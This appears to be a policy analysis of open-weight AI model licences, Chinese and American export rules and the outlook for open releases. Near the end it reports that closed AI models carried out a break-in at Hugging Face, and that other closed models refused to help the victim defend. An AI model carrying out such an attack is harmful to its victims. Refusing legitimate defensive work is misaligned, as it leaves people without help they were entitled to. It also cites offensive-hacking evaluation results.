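The licence for *Kimi K3* defines a host as a business that lets outsiders run or fine-tune the model with real control over the inputs, settings or training data. An app with K3 built into one feature doesn't count. A host needs Moonshot's agreement if it and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million, including revenue unrelated to K3. A cloud company with sales of $25 million would need agreement even if K3 brought in only $100,000. A hospital chain with sales of $5 billion can run K3 for its own staff without agreement, because it isn't offering the model to outsiders.

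Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. According to Outlook Business, Moonshot has reportedly asked large American cloud providers for a share of their revenue from K3, and it already has such a deal with the Chinese firm Chinasoft. When DeepSeek released R1, any host could undercut DeepSeek's price. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, observed that seven companies were already offering K3 on OpenRouter the day Moonshot published its weights, most of them at Moonshot's price. The matching prices may reflect agreements with Moonshot or just the high cost of running K3.

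Z.ai's condition affects far fewer companies. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the GLM-5.3 licence works much like MIT for anyone smaller than the giant cloud providers. The smaller Flash version uses the MIT licence itself, and by 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model. Flash's size probably explains more of that difference than its licence does, since many more people can run it.

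### Enforcing terms on a public file

Moonshot and Z.ai, like American developers, may be able to enforce a licence for weights only against those who accepted it. The licences also cover the accompanying code, which copyright protects more clearly, but a host can write its own code or use vLLM's. Developers also cannot see what people do with a copy on their own servers.

Large hosts are much easier to hold to the licence terms. They advertise which models they offer, their customers want to know that the product is legal, and they will want early access to the next model. Databricks, an American data company, passes conditions on to its own customers, who may not remove Moonshot's notices. It can also suspend anyone it reasonably suspects of breaking the terms. K3's licence can therefore raise money from businesses that operate openly, but it does little to control anyone else.

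This makes GLM-5.3's security review a weak safety measure. It applies to the companies with the largest security departments but not to a criminal running the model on rented chips. Z.ai also decides, within reason, what the review involves, and the English text doesn't define "affiliates". An American cloud provider may not want to be inspected by a company on the US Entity List. The clause gives Z.ai some influence over how the biggest clouds offer its model, and Z.ai may value that more than the security.

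### Beijing's promise and its export rules

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched K3, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that the world should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), the full text, contains only that general line on openness and doesn't mention weights, though many people took it as a commitment to go on publishing them. His next point was that AI must be secure and controllable.

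Ten days before the speech, Reuters had reported that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026)). In May, a group of legal scholars had proposed three levels of control, according to Quartz (2026). Ordinary open-source software would only need to be registered, more capable tools would go through a security check, and the most powerful models would stay inside China or remain unpublished.

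In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. Days later, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying that companies could carry on selling "as usual".

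*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the proposal would cover the transfer of the technology itself, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through an API, website or app. Washington, by contrast, treated access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export in June. If Beijing adopted the proposal and applied it strictly, a Chinese developer could sell API access worldwide but would need the government's cooperation to publish the weights. That would give developers a new reason to keep their weights closed, though officials have so far approved the releases.

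### What Washington has adopted

In July 2026 some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". It argued that open models lower prices, let customers control their own data and keep AI from depending on a few providers. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies had signed by 2 August.

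Most of the signatories would gain from cheap models. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, and cloud companies host open models. Replit builds a coding tool on other companies' models, and its president told Fortune (2026) that he opposed a ban. OpenAI's signature is more surprising, because two days before the letter's date, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials about the risks of powerful open weights. The positions are compatible, since OpenAI wanted national rules for evaluating models, but signing also kept it on good terms with its customers and suppliers.

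Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban. He said a ban would shield American companies from competition without stopping attackers. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. David Sacks had warned that such scrutiny could protect the largest companies from smaller ones.

As of December, the adopted measures were much milder than a ban.

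| Measure | What it does to open weights | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, August | Exempts open models after release | Adopted, voluntary |
| Liability for companies that host Chinese models | Would make hosting riskier | Considered in 2025, not adopted |
| China FIREWALL Act | Would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them | Introduced 1 October |
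| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Would bar the Pentagon from using listed Chinese models or their derivatives | Not law by mid-October |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access to chips | Makes it harder for Chinese laboratories to rent chips abroad | In force since 16 November |

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the framework as a way for developers to submit closed models for review before release. The government doesn't plan to publish the framework. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

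The two bills would affect more than the government's own computers. Section 1651 covers models "substantially derived" from a listed one by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. An American start-up that built its product on Kimi could lose the Pentagon as a customer, and might choose a different model for all its customers to avoid maintaining two versions. A company that had trained its model partly on Kimi's answers would have to work out whether the model was "substantially" derived from Kimi.

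The chip rule described in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and some other countries to identify their end users. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. The rule doesn't mention downloads, but it may still reduce the supply of open weights more than the bills would, if Chinese laboratories can no longer rent enough chips to train models near the frontier.

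### Will the releases end?

Schaefer summarises two reasons people give for expecting open releases to end: frontier models cost more each year, so developers need more revenue, and stronger models are more dangerous to publish.

The revenue problem is real. Swift cites a large commercial AI gateway where open models handle 29% of the usage and earn under 4% of the spending. Customers there pay closed providers about ten times as much per token:

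(96 ÷ 71) ÷ (4 ÷ 29) ≈ 9.8

An open-weight developer doesn't even receive all of its 4%, because some goes to other hosts. Moonshot's licence for K3 is one response. If hosts pay for K3, Moonshot has less reason to withhold the next model's weights, so stricter licence terms may help keep weights public.

The danger from open weights is also growing. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on 100 tasks that involve exploiting compiled programs, it took full control of the target in 4% of its attempts, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview, according to figures that Willison quotes. The previous GLM never did. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 on 25 August, 140 days after Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview over its hacking abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai briefly held back the weights because of the risk.

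So far the prediction has mostly been wrong about China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says that observers have expected Beijing to close the country's AI ever since R1, but "the open releases have kept coming". Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 Max private in May 2026, then promised weights for Qwen 3.8 Max two months later. The technology analyst Ben Thompson suspects that Xi's speech influenced the change. Moonshot met its own deadline for K3.1 Pro in November.

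Two years of releases are limited evidence that releases will continue for the next two. For most of that time, Chinese open-weight models were well behind on the most dangerous skills, so the Chinese government had little reason to stop their release. Meta's change of course also shows that an individual company can move away from open weights, as predicted.

Developers could also keep releasing weights but make the releases less useful by delaying them. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights three days after its subscribers got the model. The wait was about 11 days for GLM-5.3, and Moonshot took 11 days for K3 and 12 for K3.1 Pro. A developer that wanted more revenue could extend the wait to three months and still call its models open.

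The opposite argument is that some supplier will always gain by publishing. The eight in the first table have different businesses, and a company that is behind can win attention by giving away what the leader sells. If each of the eight had an even chance of stopping, and they decided independently, all of them would stop with a probability of only

0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4%

But they don't decide independently. If one decision in Beijing settled the matter for the four Chinese companies and one in Washington for the three American ones, with Mistral choosing for itself, there would be only three decisions:

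0.5³ = 12.5%

The even odds are invented, but the calculation shows how much the argument depends on governments staying out of it.

The argument also implies only that someone will publish open weights, not that the model will be strong. At its release, Ergo was nearly three times as far behind the closed frontier as K3.1 Pro had been at its own. Amazon built Ergo to be cheap, so it could perhaps build a stronger model if it tried. But if the Chinese companies stopped publishing today, a customer shut out of Claude and GPT would soon have to choose between an ageing Chinese model and one released about six months behind the frontier.

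### Weights that nobody can recall

If someone found a serious danger in GLM-5.3, Z.ai couldn't switch the model off as Anthropic did with Fable. The industry's letter concedes this and adds that modified versions are hard to trace.

The letter replies that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that more people can find and fix the flaws in a model they can examine. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders can't see. The break-in at Hugging Face supports all of this. Closed models carried out the attack, and when other closed models refused to help the victim, the victim used an open one instead.

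Amodei doubts that defenders will always benefit more. A software company can patch a flaw within days of learning about it. If a model helped someone turn a virus into a weapon, a defence would take years to develop and distribute, even with an effort like the one that produced the COVID-19 vaccines. The letter's reply is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biology, and a released model can help with both.

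Lambert relies instead on the lag between closed and open-weight models. Closed models reach each dangerous ability first, which gives everyone some time to prepare before an open-weight model has it. He thinks even Mythos would have done relatively little harm as a free download, but he expects much stronger models to be different and wants the best ones to stay closed for several months first. Customers want the lag as short as possible, and by November it had fallen to about two months on general benchmarks.

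Governments have few ways to lengthen it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right points. The United States can restrict chips, hosting and its own purchases, but none of these restrictions removes a file from an attacker's computer. A safety test would have to come before publication, and Amodei accepts that it would need China's participation. Beijing is the only government that can require testing before release for most of the strongest open-weight models. Schaefer expects it to require more of this testing and to tighten its rules on what companies may publish.
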